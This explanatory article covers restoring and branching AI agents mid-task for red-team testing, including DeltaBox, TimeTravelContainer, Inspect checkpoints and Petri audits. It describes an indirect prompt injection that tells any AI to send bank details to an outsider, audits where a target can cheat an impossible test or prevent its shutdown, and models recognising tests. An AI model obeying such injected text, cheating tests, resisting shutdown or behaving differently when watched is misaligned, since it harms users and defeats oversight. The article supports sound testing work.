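# Saved states, replays and mid-task starts in the adversarial testing of AI agents

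## Why testers start in the middle, and what they save

Adversarial testing of an AI agent, or red-teaming, means attacking the agent to find out whether its safeguards hold. An agent is a language model that acts in steps. At each step it calls a tool, for example to search a mailbox, open a file or run a command, and uses the result to choose its next action. A program around the model, called the scaffold, holds the prompt, the tools and the history, and passes the results back to the model. Companies now give agents tasks that run to hundreds of steps, and some attacks can only work late in such a task because the agent doesn't encounter the material that carries them until then. A tester who wants to try forty wordings of one of these attacks must either bring the agent to the same late point forty times or find a way to start there.

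To start an agent mid-task, testers can save a run part-way and branch from it, replay a recorded run with one step changed, or write a history for the agent and let it continue from the end. These methods save time and money, but an agent placed mid-task may behave differently from one that worked its way there.

### A task of 200 steps

Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile a quarter's supplier invoices. The episode, meaning the whole run from first instruction to end, takes 200 steps, each with one model call and one tool call. The agent searches the mailbox, copies figures into a spreadsheet, files attachments and asks a colleague a question by chat. At step 150 it opens a supplier's terms document from a shared folder. Somebody outside the company has added a paragraph to the document, instructing any AI that reads it to send the quarter's bank details to an outside address.

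This is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never talks to the agent but hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working. The damage would happen in the last 50 steps. The agent may ignore the paragraph, report it, obey it at once, or obey it 30 steps later when it sends out its summary.

As the episode goes on, the transcript (the record of messages, tool calls and tool results) grows and the environment state changes. The environment state is everything outside the model that its actions can alter, such as the files, the mailbox and the half-filled spreadsheet.

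A tester wants to know whether any version of the hidden paragraph works, how often, and what stops it when it fails, which might be the model's training or a filter on tool results. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, give two reasons why developers want many such tests. Before release, the tests measure how vulnerable a system is, and the successful attacks become training data for defences and for stronger automated attackers.

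Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker achieves the goal. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how successes were counted. Wang and colleagues count a test case as a success if any of up to ten attempts succeeds. On their 21 test cases from the IPIArena benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the target, the rate is 28.6% with one attempt and 42.9% with up to ten.

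### What one attempt costs

An attempt on the invoice agent needs 200 model calls, time for the tools to run, and a fresh environment. If the agent obeyed the paragraph in attempt 7, it sent an email and perhaps altered a spreadsheet, so the tester has to rebuild the mailbox, folders and accounts before attempt 8.

Repeating full runs adds little to the hosting bill but a lot of waiting. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists a fee of $0.08 per hour of running session for a hosted agent, on top of the price of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If each step takes half a minute, a 200-step run lasts 100 minutes and costs about 13 cents in hosting. But an attacker that learns from each failure has to make its attempts one after another, so ten full runs take 16 hours and 40 minutes. A tester who could run the first 150 steps once and only the last 50 ten times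 would wait 5 hours and 25 minutes.

Model calls are the expensive part of testing, and repeated attempts multiply them. PIMiner, an automated attacker built by Wang and colleagues, uses language-model agents to refine a hidden instruction over up to ten attempts per test case. A single case often takes several rounds between attacker and target, and every extra token in the attacker's context is charged again in each round. PIMiner's attacker therefore receives a short selection of earlier lessons instead of the full record. Wang and colleagues also designed the system by hand, because an automatic search over possible designs would need a new set of attacks for every candidate, which they judged too expensive at scale.

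Their training phase covered 160 pairings of a test case with a target model. They estimate that the attacker took in about 78 million tokens, roughly 80% of them from cache, and cost about $115. The targets took in about 7.9 million tokens and cost about $20. Methods that train an attacker by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) need many more calls to the target. Wang and colleagues give the example of 10,000 calls, which can cost more than $100 with a target such as GPT-5.

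Those are short tasks. If the invoice agent's history grows by 1,000 tokens at every step, one full run sends about 20 million input tokens to the model, more than twice what all of PIMiner's targets took in during training. So on long tasks, running the target can easily become the larger part of the bill, though it was the smaller part for Wang and colleagues. Starting in the middle of a task reduces this part.

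### Three ways to skip the first 150 steps

The prefix is the part of an episode before the test begins, here steps 1 to 150. A mid-trajectory start is a test that begins after a prefix. An end-to-end run is a test in which the agent does everything from the first step.

To fork a saved state, the tester lets the agent work until it has asked for the supplier's document but not yet received it. The tester then stops the run and saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the transcript, the environment state, or both. The tester starts one continuation from this checkpoint for each attack variant, giving the agent a different version of the document each time.

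To replay with an altered step, the tester reruns a recorded episode with one thing changed. Up to the change, the scaffold issues the recorded actions and needs no model calls. It can carry out those actions again, which rebuilds the environment but takes tool time, or it can return the recorded results, in which case the files and messages they describe don't exist in the environment. After the change, the recording is of little use. The recorded step 151 responds to the document as it was before the change, so the live agent has to take over.

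A tester prefills a history by placing text or actions in the transcript as the model's own, although the model did not produce them there. Nobody needs to have run the task, but the history may mention a spreadsheet that does not exist. The tester can build a matching spreadsheet or use a tool simulator, a language model that invents the results of tool calls in place of a real environment.

Two questions sort these methods better than their names do.

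| Shortcut | What does the tester restore? | Who produced the prefix? |
|---|---|---|
| Fork of a saved state | Transcript, environment state or both | Usually the tested agent |
| Replay with an altered step | Transcript; environment state only if the recorded actions run again | Whichever agent made the recording |
| Prefilled history | Transcript, plus whatever environment the tester builds to fit | A person, a script or another model |

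An agent's later actions are meaningful only if the tester has restored the state they depend on. If the tester restores only the transcript, the agent may try to open a spreadsheet mentioned there at step 160 and find it missing, and from then on the test is partly about how the agent handles a missing file. A transcript is trivial to copy, but copying a mailbox, a file system and live processes quickly enough to branch forty times is an engineering problem that systems such as DeltaBox are built to solve.

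Even a replayed transcript can be incomplete. Many current models write out reasoning between their actions, and this reasoning is part of the history. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Prompt caching*, the company's interface drops some of Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning when a user replays the conversation to an earlier model. The earlier model then continues from actions without all of the reasoning that led to them.

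Two terms from reinforcement learning describe who produced a prefix. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. An on-policy prefix is one the tested agent produced itself under the tested conditions, with the same model version, scaffold, prompt and tools. An off-policy prefix comes from a person, a script or another model.

A tester can easily use an off-policy history by accident. A recording from last month's model version is off-policy for this month's. If the company adds a warning about suspicious documents to the agent's prompt and wants to know whether it helps, a checkpoint from before the change is no longer on-policy, since an agent with the warning might have worked differently from step 1 onward. A fork can therefore have an off-policy prefix, and a history that the tester pastes in as plain text can be on-policy if the tested agent wrote it under the same conditions.

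Some models can tell that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), or that someone inserted or edited earlier turns attributed to them (prefill awareness). A supplied history that the model didn't write may contain more clues to either.

### Counting steps, then tokens

Testing 40 versions of the hidden paragraph in end-to-end runs takes the agent 40 × 200 = 8,000 steps. If all 40 versions start from one shared run of the first 150 steps, the total is 150 + 40 × 50 = 2,150 steps, a saving of 73%. A tester who distrusts a single prefix might run the first 150 steps ten separate times and start four versions from each. That takes 10 × 150 + 40 × 50 = 3,500 steps and still saves 56%.

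Providers bill by the token, though, and steps differ in length. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends the whole history again at every step, and late steps carry the longest history. Suppose that the history grows evenly, by one unit per step. Step *k* then has *k* units of input, and a run of *n* steps has

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

units in total. For 200 steps this gives 20,100 units. The first 150 steps account for 11,325 of them and the last 50 for 8,775, so the final quarter of the run holds about 44% of its input. The shortcut skips the cheap part.

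Forty full runs come to 804,000 units. One shared prefix with forty endings comes to 11,325 + 40 × 8,775 = 362,325 units, so the saving is about 55%, down from 73%. With ten prefixes, the saving drops from 56% to about 42%.

The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for other tasks. If the attack arrives a fraction *f* of the way through, a tester with a very large number of variants can save at most a fraction *f* of the steps and about *f*² of the input tokens. For the invoice agent, those limits are 75% and 56%. For an attack at the halfway point, they are 50% and 25%, and the savings start to look modest.

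The estimate of the token saving assumes that each step adds the same amount of text, but a step that opens a contract adds far more than one that sends a chat message. Some scaffolds also summarise old history once it gets long, which keeps late steps from growing and raises the token saving towards the step saving.

### What caching does to the bill

Model providers use prompt caching to reduce repeated processing of the same text. When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token. According to OpenAI's documentation, prompt caching stores those results for the beginning of a prompt so that a later request with the same beginning can reuse them.

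With Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale for technical work, a token read from cache costs a fortieth as much as a fresh input token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from cache. Storing new text in the cache costs a little more than ordinary input, at $10 per million tokens according to *Prompt Caching*, Artificial Analysis' comparison of providers.

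With 1,000 new tokens per step, a full run of the invoice task has 20.1 million input tokens and costs $160.80 without caching. With caching, each step reads the old history from the cache and stores only the newest 1,000 tokens. The full run then reads 19.9 million tokens for $3.98 and stores 200,000 for $2.00, for a total of $5.98. The table applies these prices to the forty variants. Its last row adds the model's output, assuming the model writes 300 of the 1,000 tokens at each step.

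| | 40 full runs | One shared prefix | Ten prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent steps | 8,000 | 2,150 (−73%) | 3,500 (−56%) |
| Input tokens, millions | 804 | 362 (−55%) | 464 (−42%) |
| Input cost without caching | $6,432 | $2,899 (−55%) | $3,714 (−42%) |
| Input cost with caching | $239 | $94 (−61%) | $127 (−47%) |
| Input and output with caching | $335 | $119 (−64%) | $169 (−50%) |

Caching saves much more than branching does. Forty full runs with caching cost a twelfth of what the shared prefix costs without caching. Branching saves a slightly larger percentage once caching is on, because re-reading is nearly free and the remaining cost, for new text and output, grows with the number of steps. But the dollar saving on input falls from about $3,500 to about $146.

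A tester with a normal research budget could reasonably pay the $335 to run all forty variants end to end. A shortcut is more useful when there are thousands of attempts, as there are with an attacker that learns by reinforcement. On the same assumptions, 10,000 full runs cost about $84,000, and 10,000 endings from one prefix cost about $28,500. Waiting time is a separate reason to use a shortcut, and caching does little to reduce the time that tools take.

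All these figures assume that the cache works every time, but a forked test can easily miss it. OpenAI notes that a change anywhere in the prompt prevents reuse from that point on. This is harmless if the only change is the document at step 150, but if the tester alters step 20 of a recording, the model has to process nearly the whole history again the first time it reads the altered version.

The stored text also expires. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it, while OpenAI keeps it for at least thirty minutes on its recent models. An ending of 50 half-minute steps lasts 25 minutes. If a tester runs the endings one after another with the five-minute default, the shared prefix will have expired each time, and storing its 150,000 tokens again costs $1.50, compared with 3 cents to read them. Over the forty variants, the input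 bill rises from $94 to about $151, and the saving over full runs falls from 61% to 37%. Anthropic also offers a one-hour lifetime at twice the ordinary input price, which would avoid this for about $2.40 if the same multiple applies to Fable 5.2.

If the tester starts all forty endings at once, they can't reuse the stored prefix, because it becomes available only once the first response has begun. The tester should instead start one ending, wait for the model to begin its reply, and then start the other thirty-nine.

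### The average behind a success rate

The price of a shortcut is easier to work out than its effect on the result. Let *s* stand for the complete state at the moment the supplier's document arrives, transcript and environment together. This state varies from run to run even with the same agent and the same task, because the model chooses its words with some randomness and small differences add up over 150 steps. Write *d(s)* for the probability that an end-to-end run reaches the document in state *s*, and *q(s)* for the probability that the attack succeeds from there. The success rate of an end-to-end test is an average over the states that the agent reaches:

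ASR(end-to-end) = Σₛ d(s) · q(s)

A mid-trajectory start keeps *q* and replaces *d* with *μ*, a set of weights that the tester picks:

ASR(mid-trajectory) = Σₛ μ(s) · q(s)

The two are sure to agree if *μ* equals *d* or if the attack works equally well from every state, and otherwise they agree only by coincidence.

As an invented example, suppose that in one run out of five the agent has already exchanged emails with this supplier by step 150, and that the attack then succeeds 80% of the time, against 5% in all other runs. The true rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. A tester with one shared prefix will measure a rate near either 80% or 5%, and adding branches will only make the wrong figure look more precise, because branches from one prefix are not independent trials. Using ten separate prefixes, which takes 1,350 extra steps, gives the right average over many repetitions of the test,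 but about one time in nine all ten will miss the vulnerable state (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

In some runs, the agent never opens the document. If it opens the document in 60% of episodes and the attack succeeds in 30% of those, an end-to-end test gives a success rate of 18%, while a start at step 150 gives 30%. The 18% estimates how often the attack would succeed against the deployed agent, and the 30% estimates how often it would succeed once the agent has opened the document. A tester who publishes the 30% has to add that the agent was certain to read the document.

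With an on-policy prefix, the tester knows that the agent can reach the chosen state because it did so once. An off-policy prefix gives no such assurance. Its history may be tidier than anything the agent produces, or may contain a decision the agent would never make, in which case *d(s)* is practically zero. A successful attack from that state still shows how the model behaves there, but running more branches from the same history cannot show whether the agent would ever reach that state on its own.

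## DeltaBox: saving and forking a whole working environment

Restoring only the transcript does not restore the invoice agent's spreadsheet or any programs the agent was running. By step 150 the agent may have started a database program, and its later steps may depend on that program still running.

DeltaBox is a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run commands without touching the rest of the machine. It saves the agent's files and running programs together and can restore them in about two milliseconds. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei first described it in May 2026.

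### Restoring the transcript alone

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured how much a partial restore loses. They recorded agents on tasks the agents could finish, then replayed each recording, crashed the sandbox once at a random point and restored it in different ways. The model's words came from the recording, so the model could not have caused a failure by deciding differently. The table gives the share of runs that still ended correctly.

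| What came back after the crash | Terminal-Bench, Claude Code | Terminal-Bench, iFlow | SWE-bench, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Transcript and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Transcript, files and running programs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and its checks cover the whole sandbox, including programs that should still be running. In SWE-bench, agents fix bugs in software projects and are evaluated on the final patch, so the files are enough for grading.

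A live model can sometimes repair a broken environment. In a separate trial on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, a live model finished 28% of runs after a transcript-only restore, while replay finished 6%. But when the files were also restored, the live model finished 34% and replay 48%. Wu, Chang and colleagues suggest that when an agent notices missing state, its corrective steps push the run further off course. An attack tester would then be measuring the attack in a state that the deployed agent rarely reaches.

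The agent may also fail to notice that its files don't match its conversation. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that patches a vulnerable file, tests the patch and records that the tests passed. If someone restores the conversation from after the test and the files from before the patch, the agent may submit the vulnerable file without testing it again. Ordinary use can cause this mismatch, since the coding agent Cline lets users restore the conversation and files separately.

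### How DeltaBox saves and restores

A full copy of a sandbox is slow to make, and nearly all of it would match the previous copy. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that one step of a coding agent changed on average 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of file data. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes.

DeltaBox stores files in a stack of read-only layers with one writable layer on top, which the agent sees as one ordinary directory. To save a state, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. Later edits go into the new layer, so the frozen files don't change. To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox switches to that checkpoint's stack and adds a new writable layer. Linux's existing layered file system fixes the stack at the start, so changing it would mean restarting the agent's process, which took between 0.4 and 17 seconds in these workloads. DeltaBox's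 modified version switches stacks in 0.19 milliseconds while files stay open.

To save running programs, DeltaBox uses fork(), a Linux system call that duplicates a process. The duplicate shares the original's memory at first, and Linux copies a page of memory only when one of the two processes writes to it. Once the agent finishes an action and its process is idle, DeltaBox duplicates the process and freezes the duplicate to serve as a template. In the background, it also writes the changed memory to disk with CRIU, a Linux tool for saving processes, in case the template is lost.

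All this happens while the agent waits for the model's reply. A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds on average and a reply usually takes seconds, so checkpointing doesn't delay the agent. A separate program in the sandbox holds the connection to the model. Otherwise, the template would contain a half-open connection, and a process made from the template could fail as soon as it tried to use the connection.

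To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox kills the current agent process, switches the file layers and duplicates the template. The new process continues from the instruction right after the checkpoint. DeltaBox can also make many copies from one template, each with its own writable layer. In batches of up to 64, each copy took between 0.55 and 5.1 milliseconds.

Templates occupy memory, so DeltaBox can cap their number and drop the least recently used. If a checkpoint's template has been dropped, DeltaBox rebuilds the process from the disk image and loads pages of memory as the process accesses them. This took 9.29 milliseconds on average. DeltaBox also uses the disk image if the agent had other threads or child processes running at the checkpoint, because fork() duplicates only the thread that calls it. An invoice agent with a database program running in the background would always be restored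 by this slower method, and restoring a large database could well take more than 9 milliseconds.

An optional setting saves memory by skipping the process checkpoint after read-only actions, such as searching a file. In one measured search, 77% of checkpoints followed such actions. To return to a point without a process checkpoint, DeltaBox restores the nearest earlier full checkpoint and reruns the reads that came after it. If a tester swaps a document between restores and the new version is already in place when the reads rerun, an earlier step may return text that the agent never saw at that point.

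### Latency, memory and disk writes

Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, with an agent that explores a tree of possible fixes and keeps backtracking. A run averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores. They compared DeltaBox with five other ways to save both files and process state, including CubeSandbox and E2B, two sandbox products that snapshot a whole virtual machine.

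| Method | Save (ms) | Restore (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, re-run all earlier actions | 313 | 14,221 |
| Firecracker virtual-machine snapshots | 648 | 2,568 |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |

Over 12 replayed searches, saving and restoring added 1–2% to the running time with DeltaBox, 64–86% with E2B and 74–104% with CubeSandbox.

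DeltaBox gains its speed by using more memory. When it kept every template, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints and kept growing until the virtual machine ran out. It uses the disk more sparingly, because an edited file shares its unchanged blocks with the older version. For an edit to a file of 128–256 KiB, this sharing cut the data physically written from 320.5 to 174 KiB.

### Forking a live tool session

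*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for tools that DeltaBox's fast route cannot copy. The system, which NVIDIA released in November 2026, forks an interactive program while it runs, with all its threads, memory, files and internal network connections. It builds on gVisor, a Google program that does the work of the Linux kernel as an ordinary application. gVisor therefore holds the state of every process in the sandbox and can copy it without administrator rights or changes to the machine's own kernel. As in DeltaBox, copies share memory until one of them writes to it.

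The test cases come from chip design, where tools hold many gigabytes in memory and take minutes to start. The usual way to clone a session of the layout program Innovus is to save its state, start a second session and load the state into it. For one design, this took 86.5 seconds, while TimeTravelContainer took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, the time fell from 185.7 to 3.01 seconds. Six copies of the smaller session used 12.2 GB of memory after each had done some work of its own, compared with 27.9 GB for six separate sessions.

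In another workflow, an agent repairs layout errors and checks each candidate with a program called KLayout. Over ten rounds, forking a prepared session made the work 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast on small designs and cut the time for the largest from 23.7 hours to 2.5. Guo and colleagues replayed fixed tool commands without running a model, so these times leave out the model's thinking. A real agent would save a smaller share of its total time, and an agent whose tools start quickly would save much less.

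### What carries over to attack testing

Both systems are meant for search, in which an agent branches and backtracks constantly. The invoice test needs only one checkpoint and forty restores. At E2B's speed the forty restores take 17 seconds, while a single continuation takes 25 minutes, so it hardly matters here whether a restore takes 2 milliseconds or 400. Restore speed begins to matter when the continuations are very short, for example when the tester only wants to see the agent's first action after it opens the document, or restores at every step of a run to find the weakest step.

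Attack testers have more use for the pairing of files with processes, and for the shared memory, which lets one machine run more branches at once. They can also copy how DeltaBox handles software tests, which tend to leave stray files behind. DeltaBox saves the state, runs the tests, records the result and restores the saved state. A tester could use the same method midway through a run to check whether the agent has already leaked something, without leaving any trace of the check.

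Isolation is a bigger worry than speed. DeltaBox runs many branches in one virtual machine, where they share the kernel, the program that connects to the network, and all files outside the task's directory. DeltaBox doesn't checkpoint any of these. That is tolerable for an agent that fixes bugs in one project. But an agent that obeys a malicious instruction may change a start-up script outside that directory, and the next branch would then start in a compromised machine. For attack tests, a snapshot of the whole virtual machine is probably better, and it is fast enough at about half a second per restore.

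Neither paper includes an attack or compares the behavior of restored and uninterrupted agents. Dong and colleagues ran 61 checks on their file layers, and Guo and colleagues confirmed that the layout checker produced the same results with and without forking. If the files, processes and transcript are all restored exactly, the model should receive the same next request as in the original run, so there is little reason to expect a different success rate from that state. This applies only when everything the agent interacts with is inside the sandbox.

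### The world outside doesn't roll back

Wu, Li and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model. Let *S* be the state inside the checkpoint and *W* the state of the world outside, including remote services, mailboxes, databases and other people. If the tester saves at time *t*₀ and restores at a later time *t*₁, the agent resumes in

(*S* at *t*₀, *W* at *t*₁)

In an uninterrupted run, both parts always come from the same moment, so the restored combination may be one that the agent could never reach on its own.

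Restoring a checkpoint does not undo an email that the agent sent after it. Time will also have passed, so an agent whose history ends on Tuesday morning may find messages dated Thursday, which could also reveal that it is in a test. Its login may have expired, while single-use credentials may become valid again if the record of their use was part of the restored state. Saved information may also be out of date. In an example from Wu, Li and colleagues, an agent saves a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents, one of them leaves the company, and the restored agent keeps sending documents to that person.

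Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reproduced a failure of this kind in *ACRFence*, using a simulated bank. They ran Qwen3-32B in Claude Code and used Claude Code's built-in checkpoints. A user asks the agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank pays. The agent then requests a receipt, a malformed answer crashes it, and the framework restores the checkpoint from just before the payment. The transcript now has no record of the payment, so the agent sends it again with a new reference number. The bank rejects a repeated request only if the reference number matches an earlier one, so the second payment goes through and Bob ends up with $1,000.

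The payment went out twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The bank's safeguard relies on programs repeating a request unchanged, but a language model writes the request from scratch each time.

In an attack test, the branches can also affect one another. Suppose all forty continuations of the invoice task use the same real mailbox. In the first, the agent asks a colleague about an invoice, and the colleague answers. The second starts from a checkpoint saved before anyone had asked, but the agent finds the answer in its inbox. What it does next depends partly on the first branch, so the forty results are no longer independent measurements of one state.

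The cleanest fix is to run the mail server inside the sandbox, so that the snapshot includes it. If that's impossible, the tester can reset a private copy of the service before each branch or have a language model simulate it, which has its own problems. Zheng and colleagues propose, but have not yet built and tested, a filter that logs irreversible tool calls and, when a restored agent repeats one, returns the recorded answer instead of running the call again.

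### What Inspect saves

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), now supports checkpoints, mainly so that long evaluations can resume after a crash. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, a checkpoint contains the agent's messages, any other state the agent registers, Inspect's record of events, and the files in chosen sandbox directories (by default, only the home directory). Inspect saves checkpoints between turns, normally every 500,000 tokens.

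After a crash, Inspect starts a fresh sandbox, runs the set-up script, copies the saved files in and continues from the latest checkpoint. It loses running programs, open connections, the contents of memory and any changes to files outside the chosen directories. This is roughly the "transcript and files" restore that Wu, Chang and colleagues tested, which was enough for every SWE-bench run but for fewer than half of the Terminal-Bench runs. Inspect's restore could succeed less often if the agent has installed software outside its home directory.

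The documentation covers resuming an interrupted test case, but not starting several different continuations from one checkpoint. Inspect deletes its checkpoints after a successful run by default. A tester can set it to keep them, but would have to build the branching. For safety, Inspect also won't restore a snapshot if the captured directories contain a program file that runs with its owner's privileges. An attacker might well get an agent to create such a file, and the tester then couldn't resume the run from any checkpoint that includes it.

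METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, offers Inspect's checkpoints on its own platform, Hawk. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* warns that most current agents don't support them yet, and that a run with an unsupported agent produces no checkpoints and no error. Hawk leaves the feature off by default and saves no sandbox files unless the user names the directories to save. It doesn't store passwords or keys, so the user has to supply them again when resuming a run. UK AISI is still fixing the feature, and its list of changes since the Inspect release of 28 October 2026 includes two repairs to resuming.

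The table compares these systems with LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. None of them restores the outside world.

| System | Transcript | Files | Running programs | Several continuations from one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Inspect | Yes | Chosen directories | No | Not documented |
| E2B | If the agent runs inside the sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
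| DeltaBox | If the agent runs inside the sandbox | Task directory | Yes | Yes |
| TimeTravelContainer | If the agent runs inside the sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many evaluation set-ups keep the agent's program outside the sandbox and only send commands in. A tester who uses E2B with such a set-up, for example, has to save the transcript separately and make sure that it comes from the same step as the saved sandbox.

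## Petri: an automated tester that rewinds the conversation

Petri is an open-source program that looks for bad behaviour in a model by holding simulated conversations with it. When a conversation leads nowhere, Petri can rewind it to an earlier message and try something else. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending a real email, are rarely a problem because the emails, files and colleagues in these conversations are usually text that a second language model makes up.

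Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools.

### One audit, turn by turn

Petri uses three models. The auditor plans and runs the test, the target is the model under test, and the judge scores the transcript afterwards. The tester supplies a seed instruction, which is a short description of the scenario. In the example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't know it, and tries to get the target to support a destructive plan.

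The auditor first writes a system prompt for the target, declares any tools the scenario needs and writes an opening message, for example from a user who has been awake for two days and wants to empty their savings tonight and drive to Nevada. The target then replies. In each later turn, the auditor reads the reply and writes either the next user message or the results of the target's tool calls, and the target responds. The tools don't actually run, so if the target asks to open a file, the auditor invents the contents. The audit ends when the auditor stops it or reaches the turn limit, which is 30 by default.

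The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions, such as sycophancy or signs that the target suspected a test, and cites numbered messages as evidence. It also scores the audit itself, for example on how plausible the scenario looked. Meridian Labs advises testers to check the audit scores before trusting the rest.

An auditor could simulate the invoice task in the same way, inventing the mailbox, the spreadsheet and the supplier's document with its hidden paragraph. But 30 turns are far too few for the first 150 steps, so the auditor would have to introduce the document early or begin with a user who explains that most of the work is done.

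### Rollback, restart and prefill

Suppose the target urges the user to talk to someone they trust before leaving for Nevada. The auditor can roll back to an earlier point and try a softer version of the user's message, perhaps one that leaves out the savings and asks for ideas for a spontaneous road trip. The target's history no longer contains the first attempt, but the auditor keeps a full record of the conversation and can compare the two replies. A restart is a rollback to the beginning. With a prefill, the auditor writes the opening words of the target's next reply, and the target continues from there.

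Early auditors seldom used rollback. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), they responded to a refusal by asking again in similar ways or adding pressure, and the target usually kept refusing. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks. This probably helps because a refusal left in the conversation history makes the next refusal more likely.

### How version 3 rebuilds a branch

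To rewind a conversation, Petri runs the target program again from the start and feeds it the recorded results. If the target were only a model, deleting the last few messages would be enough. In version 3, however, the target is a separate program that testers can replace with their own, and deleting messages would not reset its variables or its current position in its code.

Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri.target* describes how Petri rewinds a conversation. Petri stores each stretch of conversation as a node in a tree and records the result of every step in order, whether a message from the auditor or a reply from the model. When the auditor rolls back, Petri creates a child node and queues the recorded results up to the branch point. Each time the target program requests a message or calls the model, Petri returns the next recorded result, so the model doesn't have to generate anything.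 Once the queue is empty, the program has reached the branch point and its next call is live.

This works only if the program makes the same calls in the same order both times. For example, a custom target that checks the clock might request a tool result on its second run where it had requested a user message on its first. Without a check, it would receive the wrong item, and the branch would continue from a history that never happened. Since version 3.0.4, Petri has stopped with a replay-divergence error when the next step in the queue came from a different function than the one requesting it. The check compares functions, so a program that made the same kind of call with different content could presumably still pass.

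Petri can also cache the target's replies, so a tester can rerun an evaluation without paying for them again. Unlike a provider's prompt cache, this cache returns the finished reply whenever the same input recurs. If the auditor rolled back and resent the same message to see whether a refusal was luck, an ordinary cache would return the first refusal every time, and ten tries would yield only one independent reply. Since version 3.0.6, according to Meridian Labs's changelog, Petri has included the branch's position in the tree in the key under which it stores a reply. The first branch off the original conversation is "0", and the second branch off that one is "0.1". Sibling branches therefore get fresh replies, while a rerun of the evaluation can still reproduce each branch.

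### Invented tools and real scaffolds

Rewinding takes little work in a standard audit because there is no environment outside the conversation. Petri only has to restore text, whereas DeltaBox has to restore files and processes. Without a real environment, however, the auditor must keep an imaginary company consistent while also running the test. Because it retains the abandoned branches, it may also mention a file that it invented in one of them.

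*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports that the auditor invented a new environment each time an audit was repeated from the start, so five repeats of a scenario were more like five different audits on the same topic. The remedy was to write the files, tools and auditor's instructions in advance. The experiment ran 16 scenarios five times under each method, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the target. The target noticed something odd about the data and voiced suspicion of a test in three clear cases among the 80 ordinary audits and in none of the 80 prepared ones, though these numbers are too small to show much.

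Meridian Labs offers an add-on called Dish that runs the target inside a real coding scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, so the target sees the system prompt and tool definitions it would see in normal use. According to Meridian Labs' *Dish*, the auditor still invents most tool results. Dish passes every tool call to the auditor, except calls to a few planning tools, such as to-do lists, which run for real. The scaffold also adds details like the working directory and the date. The auditor rewrites these before the target sees them, because they could contradict the scenario.

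According to Meridian Labs' *petri_dish*, rewinding is slower with Dish because it builds a new target and starts the scaffold with it for every branch, instead of just shortening a list of messages. A tester can also launch the scaffold in a copy of a real code repository so that the target reads real files. If the target can also change those files, replaying the conversation doesn't undo the changes. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a system for testing coding agents, which borrows rollback from Petri. When the agent refuses midway, the system returns to the last successful commit in Git, a program that stores versions of files. This restores only the files that Git tracks.

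### Can a judge tell an audit from real use?

A target that recognises a simulation may behave better than it would in real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how recognisable Petri's audits are. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. A judge that can't tell the two apart would pick the audit about half the time.

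The experiment included 50 audits, ten for each of five scenarios. In each scenario, the user asks the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test is impossible to pass, so the target can succeed only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge. The real transcripts came from one author's use of Claude Code. The win rate was 4.6% with standard Petri and 32.8% when the auditor could copy from a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

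The target didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. Kissane and colleagues call this result preliminary, and *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an auditor's results can be sensitive to the context it receives. The library also helped little when the scenario itself was strange. In an audit where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% with the library. A more detailed and realistic seed raised it to 15.0% without the library and 19.3% with it.

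In another experiment, Kissane and colleagues told the auditor to roll back whenever the target's reply expressed suspicion that it was being tested, rewrite the message and resend it. The final branches contained fewer such remarks, but the researchers dropped the method. A rewind can remove the remark from the transcript without making the model any less able to recognise the test.

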